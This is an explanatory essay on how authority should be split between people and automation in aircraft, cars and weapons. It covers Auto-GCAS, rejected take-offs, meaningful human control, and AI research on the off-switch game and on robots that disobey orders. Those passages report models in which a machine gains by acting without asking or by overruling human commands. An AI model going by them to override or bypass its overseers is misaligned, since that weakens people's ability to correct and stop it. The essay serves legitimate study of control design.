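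The A300-600 lacked the A320's computerised protections, but it did have a hard limit on its rudder, set by a device that reduced how far the rudder could move as speed increased. The device limited each movement but did not account for a rapid series of movements in opposite directions. The design regulations had the same gap, because they considered only one full push on a pedal followed by a return to the centre. A protection that calculated the load on the fin could probably have prevented the accident, but somebody would first have had to realise that a pilot might alternate rapidly between the pedals.

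On 15 January 2009, US Airways 1549, an A320 with the newer protections, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In the last 150 feet of the descent, the aircraft was slow enough for the angle-of-attack protection to be active. The NTSB found that the protection let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. Without it, a pilot would have had to hold the aircraft just short of a stall by feel.

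The same protection also weakened the pilot's final nose-up command. Features in its software soften the response to the stick, and they kept the aircraft from reaching the highest angle of attack that the limits would otherwise have allowed. A slightly higher nose might have softened the impact, though the NTSB concluded that the aircraft had delivered the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that time. The designers had been slightly too cautious for the last few seconds of this landing, but the protection had also removed the much greater danger of a stall close to the water.

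### Automatic recovery in fighters

Airbus's limits restrict what a pilot can command, but they would not save a pilot who commands nothing while flying towards a hillside. This happens in fighters, where a hard turn can drain blood from the pilot's brain until they pass out. Pilots also become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. Collisions with the ground account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*.

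The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, with Lockheed Martin and NASA. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind it, with flight tests on an F-16 from 2009. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The system finds the aircraft's position by GPS and scans a digital map of the terrain around and ahead of it.
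2. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape at that moment, by rolling upright and pulling up.
3. It compares this escape path with the terrain. While the path clears the ground with a margin to spare, the system leaves the pilot alone.
4. When the margin has almost gone, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control at the last instant and flies the escape.
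5. Once the aircraft is safe, it returns control to the pilot.

Host describes Auto GCAS's prompt, temporary takeover and return of control in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system, so it is not a hard limit. An unconscious pilot, however, cannot use the override. The association wanted the same kind of override for the A3XX's automatic climb.

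The designers of the fighter jet's collision-avoidance system programmed it with three goals, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last partly because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. An automatic manoeuvre can also be dangerous, for instance if the system has the wrong position. The designers decided that it was better to fail to prevent some collisions than to cause an accident or obstruct a pilot who was flying properly.

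The late trigger follows from that ranking. A conscious pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so before the last instant, so the lack of a response is good evidence that something is wrong. An earlier trigger would leave more room for errors in the map but would produce more false activations. Triggering late also leaves a pilot who disagrees with the manoeuvre very little time to judge whether the machine is right.

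The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest count, crediting the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In one early case, the system pulled up the aircraft of a pilot from an allied country who was training in Arizona. At the time, Air Force Reserve Command put the total at four. It also reported that a test squadron's commander believed the system could have saved a pilot and a photographer who died in 2001 in an F-16 without it.

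The count comes from one of the system's developers, and calling something a "save" means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is more believable because the system steps in late. The laboratory estimates that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The congressional account gives no figures for failures or unneeded recoveries, so the record of saves is much better evidence for the third goal than for the first two. Teichmann (2026) reports in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* that the Air Force is expanding and upgrading the version on the F-16.

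### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars uses radar or cameras to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and estimates the time to a collision. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does nothing or brakes too weakly. On many cars the driver can override it by steering away or pressing the accelerator firmly.

PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US government, estimated in 2025 that automatic emergency braking had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those of 2021 to 2023. The improvement suggests that developers have made the system more effective, but the percentages don't include the crashes it can cause when it brakes by mistake and the driver behind isn't expecting it.

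The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, addressed both risks in a 2024 rule. The rule requires new cars and light trucks to have the system from September 2029 and to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. In its tests for false activation, the car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It had already warned that cars built to meet the rule would brake earlier than other drivers expect, which could cause more rear-end collisions.

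## The case for letting time and uncertainty decide who is in charge

Auto-GCAS leaves a fighter pilot in charge until the last instant and then takes control, so authority depends on the time left. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, thinks the same idea should apply more widely. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), he calls it situation-adaptive autonomy, in which final authority passes between operator and machine when changing conditions make that necessary for safety.

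Inagaki objects to giving either the computer or the human permanent authority. A computer in charge will sometimes fail or act on bad data, so the operator has to keep watching it while doing their other work. He argues against permanent human authority by citing the engineer William Rouse, who observed in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for an automatic aid when they most need it. Anyone with time to instruct and supervise the aid could probably do the job alone. Inagaki thought arguments about principle could not settle the matter, so he calculated an answer for one decision that pilots have to make in seconds.

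### The rejected take-off

After an engine failure, pilots stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and continue if it is above it. A pilot who is going to stop must take the first action to slow the aircraft by the time it reaches V1. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway, the weather, and whether the aircraft could climb away with one engine out.

V1 already includes an estimate of how fast people react. Under the US certification rules, reproduced on the pilots' reference site Code7700, manufacturers can choose V1 but must allow for the pilot's reaction time after the engine fails. The official stopping distance is based on the pilot acting at V1, so a pilot who acts later needs more runway. One major US airline requires its crews to finish calling out "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches that speed. Code7700 recommends this practice to prevent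 late attempts to stop.

The rule is simple, but the pilot has one or two seconds to apply it and may not know whether an engine has failed. Inagaki's model allows for false alerts from the engine sensors and for a pilot who misunderstands a true alert, because a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Sometimes the pilot can't tell whether the alert is true, and hesitates. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, burst tyres have led pilots to stop when they should not have, and they also weaken the braking, so the aircraft needs more runway than the crew had calculated.

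Inagaki compared the expected loss with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge, given that an alert had gone off. An expected loss is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. The costs of a wrong or late decision vary with the situation. He proved that neither party should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have it, if the pilot might hesitate because he or she cannot tell whether the engine has failed.
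- In between, it depends on the situation.

Near V1, the computer can have a lower expected loss than the pilot because it acts immediately, even though it will sometimes act on a false alert and may be no better at recognising an engine failure. At low speed, acting immediately is worth little because the pilot can take a moment to check the alert without using much runway.

One difficulty is that V1 is only a rule, and OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* points out that stopping above it is sometimes the right decision. A computer in charge at that speed would have to recognise those cases, or its designers would have to accept that it would get them wrong.

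### Whether a better display is enough

Designers might avoid the problem by making the decision easier for the pilot. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki proved that if pilots were to keep authority throughout, the display would have to change to support the decision directly. He suggested a message that read "Go" or "Abort".

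*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found experimentally that such a message worked better than a conventional display. But Inagaki reports that in experiments by the same three researchers, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

This suggests that misreading the alert is only part of the problem. A pilot who sees "Abort" still has to decide whether to believe it and then act. A pilot who always obeys at once has final authority only in name, because the computer is making the decision.

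Designers also influence the decision by choosing which alerts a pilot sees, because each alert gives the pilot another reason to stop. On some airliners the fire bell does not sound until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1, even if the sensors have correctly detected an engine fire. The designers judged that a pilot is safer without the alarm in those seconds. The aviation news publisher AIN (2015) reported that 43 red or amber alerts can still appear during take-off on the Cessna Citation Mustang, a small jet with a reputation for being easy to fly. One of them indicates that both generators have failed, although the aircraft can still fly safely without them.

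### A worked example

The effect of time is easier to see in a simpler model than Inagaki's. What follows is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose that a machine's fixed rule gives the wrong answer in an emergency with probability F. A person who decides in time is wrong with probability h, and manages to decide in time with probability q. A late decision counts as wrong. The person's total chance of failure is then

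(1 − q) + qh

and the person should decide only if this is less than F. Rearranged, q must be greater than (1 − F)/(1 − h). If F is 0.2 and h is 0.05, q must exceed about 0.84. The person's judgement is four times as reliable as the rule, but the rule should still decide if the person would be late more than about 16% of the time.

Suppose the same person answers in time 99% of the time with ten seconds to decide, but only 60% of the time with one second. The person's chance of failure rises from 6% to 43%, while the rule's stays at 20%. Authority should therefore pass to the machine as time runs out, even though the person's judgement is as good as before. People under pressure probably also make more mistakes, which would raise h and mean that the machine should take over earlier.

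The answer is quite different if the rule is only a default. The person can veto it while there is time, and if the person says nothing, the machine follows the rule. The chance of failure becomes

(1 − q)F + qh

which is less than F whenever h is less than F, however small q is. With q at 0.5, the combination fails 12.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the rule alone and 52.5% for the person alone. If waiting costs nothing, a person who is more accurate than the rule should always have the veto.

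People are often late because a case is hard, and the rule may do badly in those cases too. But the rule settles the late cases whether it acts alone or is subject to a human veto, so the choice between the two designs depends on whether the person does better than the rule in the cases he or she answers in time. Designers who compare average error rates over all emergencies may choose the wrong design.

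Waiting usually adds to the chance of failure. If it adds c, the veto is worth having only when q(F − h) is greater than c. With q at 0.5, c must be below 0.075. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 72 metres of runway every second, so even a short veto period near V1 could do more harm than good. Auto-GCAS largely avoids this added risk because it calculates how long it can wait and still clear the ground.

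### Passing authority back and forth

Inagaki reviews several laboratory experiments on who should start a transfer of control. Participants did several tasks at once, such as following a moving target while managing a supply of resources. In 1991 Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed the resources more efficiently if they could choose when to hand the tracking to a computer. In 1994 Harris and colleagues found that this choice might be less useful when the workload changed suddenly or unexpectedly. A year earlier, Harris and colleagues had found that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

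Emergencies are sudden and unexpected, so the last two results favour letting the machine start the transfer. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiments measured how people coped with workload, and nobody had to prevent an accident within seconds.

The best level of automation can also depend on whether a designer cares more about speed or the operator's mental workload. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a nuclear emergency on a computer. A tube bursts in a reactor's steam generator, and either the operator or the machine has to close a valve. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Level 6, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it, took the least time on average. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator, gave the operator the least mental work.

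Moving authority between people and machines also creates a new kind of error, because operators may not know which is in charge. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. He decided to land anyway, but did not cancel the mode correctly. He pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot used the tail surfaces to raise it and climb, countering his push as if it were a disturbance. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

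Inagaki proposes an extra level, 6.5, to reduce such surprises. At this level, the machine notifies the operator of an action and then immediately carries it out, so the operator knows about the action but cannot veto it. He also suggests that operators approve life-saving automatic actions in advance. His example is the American Airlines crew near Cali, who applied full thrust to escape from high ground but left the speed brakes extended. He argues that the aircraft could have retracted the brakes automatically, since nobody would want full thrust and speed brakes at once.

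Advance approval may satisfy people who think operators should have the last word, since the operator has agreed to what the machine does. But a pilot who approves a rule before take-off, like the designers of the rule, doesn't know what the emergency will be. Advance approval works well for the speed brakes, because the pilot's latest command shows what he wants, but much less well for a decision between stopping and going.

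### The off-switch game

In the take-off problem, the pilot and the computer have the same goal and may differ only about the facts. A machine may also be uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when such a machine would gain by letting a person stop it.

In their model, a robot is considering one action. The action has some value U to a human, which may be positive or negative. The human can judge U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Its designers have programmed it to maximise value for the human. The robot can do any of three things:

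1. It can act at once and bypass the human, which produces U.
2. It can switch itself off, which produces 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which produces U, or switches the robot off, which produces 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so by waiting, the robot gets all the good outcomes and avoids all the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good.

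Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational human is worth 6, because the human prevents the whole loss. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once as long as the human is wrong less than 40% of the time. A fairly unreliable supervisor is therefore still worth listening to when the robot's own information is this poor.

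Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C

Here S measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human tends to choose well. It stops being worthwhile when the robot has a strong estimate and the human often overrules it for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car's purpose is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

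*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also allows for a human who is not always rational. So the game supports the operator's veto only if the machine is uncertain and the operator is reasonably competent.

The model leaves out time, so the robot can wait indefinitely without penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results depend on this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave had shown in 2022.

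Suppose we add a deadline to the +10 and −10 illustration, and a rational human answers in time with probability q. If silence means "stop", waiting is worth 6q, so it beats acting at once only when q is more than a third. If silence means "go ahead", waiting is worth 2 + 4q, which beats acting at once for any q above zero, as long as the delay itself loses less than 4q. The operator has the same veto in both versions, which differ only in what designers decided the machine should do when nobody answers.

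### Machines that disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modified the game so that the human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. The robot uses past orders to estimate what the human wants. They proved that if the human sometimes gives bad orders, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

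In simulations, robots chose among ten actions, each described by ten features that the human might care about. As the robots received more orders, they obeyed less and did better. Eventually they followed an order only when it called for the best available action. When the human made more mistakes, the robots eventually gained more, but they learned more slowly because the orders were poorer evidence of what the human wanted.

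The result depends on the robot having an adequate model of what people care about. When Milli and colleagues left out relevant features, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more than it needed to, but it still did better than the fully obedient robot. They concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

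They also proposed a check. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, calculates whether its own model would have led to the same action if it had seen only that order. If the model is good, the order and the model's choice should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

They advise aiming for machines that can judge when to obey, but making today's machines err on the side of obedience. This advice fits the Warsaw case fairly well. The problem with the braking logic was missing information rather than a wrong model of what the pilot wanted, but the effect was similar.

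The simulation is also a poor match for emergencies because the robot learns from many orders, whereas a flight computer may meet a particular emergency only once. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that machines can also be wrong, so operators should sometimes reject their disobedience. An operator with only a second or two needs an override for that rejection to have much effect.

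### When each side has different information

At Warsaw, the crew and the computer each had information that the other lacked. Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cases like this, in which the human and the machine each observe only part of the situation.

They illustrate it with a machine about to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The machine has the information on which version the deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

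| Human sees | Machine sees old program | Machine sees new program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the program on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the machine runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. Running the old program is a good bet because it gains 3 or loses only 1. The human then knows that any question is about the new program, which would do serious damage on version 1.0. This arrangement raises the average value to 1.75, so the machine should sometimes act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

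If one side has all the information that the other has, that side can decide alone. When each side has information the other lacks, intuition is less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make it best for the machine to defer less often. Better communication never leaves the pair worse off, but it can also lead the machine to defer less.

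A better display may not justify giving people more authority, as some designers hope. If either the person or the system could pass on all its information, the other could safely decide alone. There is rarely time for that in an emergency, so designers have to choose which few facts to pass on.

### When an override is worth the cost

An operator who takes over from a machine must shift attention and may disturb a system that was working. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, calculated when an override is worth these drawbacks.

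Suppose the machine is in control, and let D be the expected benefit of having the human in control instead. Trying to override the machine imposes a loss k on the human and succeeds with probability p, which represents how ready the human is to intervene. An override is therefore worth trying only if pD is at least k. The machine could also agree to hand over control, which always works but adds a further loss m. Agreeing is worthwhile only if m is less than (1 − p)D, the expected benefit the pair would otherwise lose because the override might fail.

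Overriding without the machine's agreement is thus best only when D lies between k/p and m/(1 − p). Such a value exists only if p is at least k/(k + m), a threshold of 0.6 when k is 0.3 and m is 0.2. If an operator's readiness falls below the threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan advise designers to alert the operator or make taking over easier. If readiness stays well above it, the operator may be interfering too much.

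A test of the method simulated a drone descending to a set height over three seconds. The "human" was a second control program that reached the height faster but at greater cost. Over 1,000 runs, the method had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human controlled the drone throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%.

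A simpler method, which gave control to the human whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a cost of 55.3. That was worse than never switching, so a plausible rule for switching control can do more harm than leaving either party in charge. The simulation involved no real people, and the method was given the correct value of p at every moment.

### Where the probabilities come from

These models all need numbers that someone has to supply before the emergency. Engineers can test how often a sensor gives false alerts, at least for failures they know about. Measuring how often pilots hesitate is much harder. Simulators can help, but pilots in a simulator expect things to go wrong, so they may react faster than they would on an ordinary flight. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p by counting how often operators intervene when they can. That may work for a task people repeat every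 day, but few pilots will ever lose an engine close to V1.

The numbers can also change once the machine is in use. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment with 20 students using a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. The cruise control could brake only gently, so an alert told the driver to take over when the car ahead braked hard. After seven trials with correct alerts, the experimenters omitted the alert. The students responded significantly later than before because they had come to rely on it. A designer who had measured their reactions before introducing the alert would have overestimated how quickly they would respond when it was missing.

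Operators also differ, and Inagaki warns that a method designed for an average operator may suit neither people with attention to spare nor those already at their limit. Drivers probably vary more than airline pilots, who get regular training. Drivers also have less time, since a collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. Both differences favour giving the machine more authority in cars, but they also make drivers' error rates harder to estimate.

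In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. If it is overconfident, it is hard to correct. But designers can't allow for their own ignorance by making the machine so uncertain that it nearly always asks a human, because it would then be of little use. The loss from such excessive caution is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from.

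Making authority depend on time and uncertainty still leaves designers to choose who decides. A pilot loses authority just below V1 because an engineer estimated, perhaps years earlier, how often pilots hesitate and how much harm a wrong decision does. The engineer has still programmed a priority, but between person and machine rather than directly between stopping and going. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, similarly warn that the guarantees of formal methods for sharing control may fail when relevant information is missing. They add that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

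This is a serious weakness, but the other positions rely on the same estimates without stating them. A designer who installs a hard limit assumes that pilots would misuse the freedom to exceed it more often than they would need that freedom, and one who installs a soft limit assumes the opposite. Writing the probabilities down at least lets other people check them and see which ones matter.

In the worked example, some designs depend on the estimates much less than others. Suppose the rule's error rate, F, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Giving the person sole authority would be justified only if their chance of answering in time exceeded 0.95 when F is 0.1, or 0.74 when F is 0.3, so the designer would need to know F quite accurately. To justify a veto with the rule as the default, the designer needs to know only that the person is wrong less often than the rule and that waiting does little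 harm. The person's error rate, h, is 0.05, so the person is more accurate than the rule across the whole range. This is a good reason to prefer a default with a veto when the estimates are poor but there is a little time to spare.

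## The case for judging human control over the whole system

Billings, Ziegler and Inagaki all asked who should decide once an emergency has begun. Supporters of meaningful human control consider everyone whose judgement shaped what the system does, including engineers who finished their work years earlier. In their view, a machine can be under human control even when it acts alone in the last second. They also hold that letting a person press the button may not give that person any real control.

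### From a campaign demand to a theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for such control over individual attacks. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the international-law scholar Lena Trabucco lists the group's three requirements. First, the people responsible for an attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a deliberate act. Third, the people responsible must answer for the result. The phrase spread quickly because diplomats who could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was could still agree that people should control weapons.

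Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff then tried to give it more content in a briefing for diplomats. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people would not accept a machine that applies force with no human control whatsoever. But someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, does not have control in any useful sense either. From these premises they derive four requirements:

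- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and something can intervene in time if the system goes wrong.
- Somebody is accountable.

"In time" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and Roff and Moyes allow another machine to intervene, so they don't require a person to react faster than people can. But they do require a person to apply legal judgement to each attack. General orders from a senior commander are not enough, because a commander can predict less about a weapon that operates over a wider area for a longer time.

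These requirements are sensible, but they don't explain what counts as control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the literature on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may fail the first condition because they see a good reason to go outside and help somebody but can't act on it. A brainwashed person may fail the second because the reasons they respond to are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people act, and apply versions of both conditions to it.

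### Tracking and tracing

An automatic lift door has to act within about a second. Suppose it has one light beam across the doorway, at an adult's waist height, and reopens if something breaks the beam.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Here the main reason is that a door should not close on a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether a belief would change if the facts did. For the door, the test has two parts:

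- If somebody were in the doorway, the door would stop.
- If nobody were there, the door would close.

A toddler can walk under the beam, so the door fails the first part. Dust on the sensor can hold it open, and this false activation means it fails the second part too. The door may still have worked perfectly for years, because nearly everyone who used it was tall enough to break the beam. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image-recognition program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well until it was shown a husky in the snow. A good record doesn't show that a system is responding to the right thing. At Warsaw, compressed landing gear was a similarly imperfect sign that the plane was on the ground.

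No sensor is perfect, and they accept that somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. An engineer who knows where the beam is, and knows that an injured child's parents could blame her, would satisfy this condition. She doesn't have to be there when the door closes. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

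Now suppose the building employs a guard who watches twelve lifts on a screen and can stop any of them with a button. The guard assumes the sensors detect everyone. The engineer knows they don't, but assumes the guard will handle the exceptions and that she is no longer responsible for the result. The door still fails the tracking condition, and now nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though a person is at the button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do.

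If the owner instead installs sensors from floor to ceiling, and an engineer tests them and accepts responsibility for their limits, the door can meet both conditions with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robotic weapons of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons well enough to start attacks unsupervised. They left open the possibility that a future, highly autonomous weapon could, if its users restricted it to suitable operations.

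Auto-GCAS probably comes close to meeting both conditions already, because it is designed to prevent crashes that even an unconscious pilot would want to avoid, and its developers tested it for years. The Warsaw braking logic is more doubtful, because it is unclear whether anyone understood how little margin Airbus's rule and Lufthansa's manual together left.

The theory also makes training part of the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high. A crew who know this can work out how much fuel they have, but a new crew will overestimate it, so the same gauge passes the tracking test with one crew and fails it with the other. Designers can also change the surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control on a road that cyclists can't enter. Preventing an emergency in this way is often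 easier than making the right decision during one.

### Matching the kind of control to the situation

Tracking and tracing don't specify how much a person has to do in a particular case. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, tried to work this out for weapons. As Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, they give the human three roles:

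- **Fail-safe actor:** the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Image-recognition systems can make mistakes that no person would, such as taking a turtle for a rifle.
- **Accountability attractor:** the person is close enough to the decision for a court to hold them responsible if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime.
- **Moral agency enactor:** the person makes the decision to kill, because a machine is not a moral agent.

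Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one kind of control can secure all three roles for every weapon. They propose if-then rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, including whether it learns or can wander in search of targets. The "then" part sets the kind of control required. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells and operates in a predictable setting, a person must supervise it and be able to veto its choices. This is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If planners have already chosen the target, a person need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed, which is closer to level 5.

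Under this proposal, a person must choose the target where no agreed rule applies, either unaided or from options that a program suggests. States would have to agree on each exception, so uncertainty about a new weapon would lead to more human control. The proposal rules out weapons that choose their own targets with no further human involvement, unless the area and time are so limited that the choice is really the user's.

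People find the fail-safe role hardest to perform when they have the least time. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervising decisions made at superhuman speed gives only an illusion of control, and that people are especially prone to trust a machine when their only job is to override it. Accountability depends less on quick reactions, since a person can answer for having switched a system on. A brief chance to veto may therefore do more to establish who is responsible than to prevent mistakes.

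The rules are also human judgements made in advance. Negotiators would decide which settings are predictable enough for a veto, but a setting can change after they have classified it, as when somebody drives across a stretch of desert that was empty.

### Control throughout a system's life

Trabucco imagines a drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests its operator's permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone fires with one second left, before the operator has answered. The strike kills six noncombatants.

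She argues that it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. The drone's developers and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas also made decisions that led to the deaths. One of these decisions was that the drone should go ahead if nobody replied, and whoever made it had far more than fifteen seconds to think.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these decisions among three groups. Developers choose the training data, the software's structure and what the operator sees. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can limit its targets, area and operating time. Operators guide it, watch it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control, because they get tired, trust the machine too much or can't keep up with it.

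Developers can influence an operator's decision even when the operator still makes it. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a display showing a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to one showing a 5% probability that it is not. Both displays give the same information, and the operator may have only a few seconds to think about it.

People who accept that control is spread out in this way still disagree about whether earlier judgements can replace a judgement on each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued in 2016 that they can, if commanders follow targeting procedures like NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody has to be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that following the procedure is enough, because commanders may not understand a complex weapon well enough to predict what it will do. Roff and Moyes reject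 replacing the judgement on each attack. They fear that armies would stretch the word "attack" until one human decision covered many strikes in different places.

They also disagree about accountability. Trabucco thinks it should not count as part of control, because punishing somebody afterwards doesn't change what the weapon did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that people who know they will have to answer for a system have a reason to prevent the harm. This seems right, provided those people can change the system.

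### Whether meaningful control is possible

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2021) doubts that people can have morally adequate control over weapons that use AI, even if a person approves each attack. She also starts from Fischer and Ravizza but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion.

One of her reasons is that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, but need time for the slower reasoning that moral decisions require. A fast machine encourages quick, automatic decisions, and people then tend to accept its recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Training might help, but frequent software updates can leave operators with an outdated understanding of how the system behaves.

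Schwarz also argues that operators can't judge a recommendation without knowing what it is based on. An operator who receives a questionable order from a commander may know the commander's background and prejudices, but usually knows much less about the data behind a program's recommendation and may not have time to find out. She worries that people who work this way for long enough will get worse at making moral decisions themselves.

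Her argument about speed is convincing for operators, but developers and commanders have more time. Her argument about opacity applies to them too, since the developers of a neural network often can't explain why it chose a particular action. Tracing doesn't strictly require such an explanation. Engineers can learn from tests that a sensor misses small children without knowing which values in the network cause the failure, but only if someone thinks to test it with small children.

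Schwarz draws on psychological research and philosophical argument rather than measurements of particular weapons, so her case gives reasons for doubt but does not show that every such system must fail. She still values meaningful human control as a legal concept because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement while armies push for more autonomy.

### The complaint that the phrase is vague

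Many people involved in the debate find the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague to use. Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" marks a question that states still have to answer, and that existing legal terms such as "attack" have no precise limits either. This is a fair defence of a phrase used in negotiations, but an engineer designing a brake controller needs a more precise definition.

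Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give engineers two conditions to meet, but much of the disagreement is then about which reasons are "relevant". They say people have to decide case by case whether these are the reasons of the operator, the designers or the legislators. In their view, a self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten customs of the road, but perhaps not its driver's personal interpretation of them. The car could therefore be under meaningful human control even when its driver cannot make it break a traffic rule to avoid a crash.

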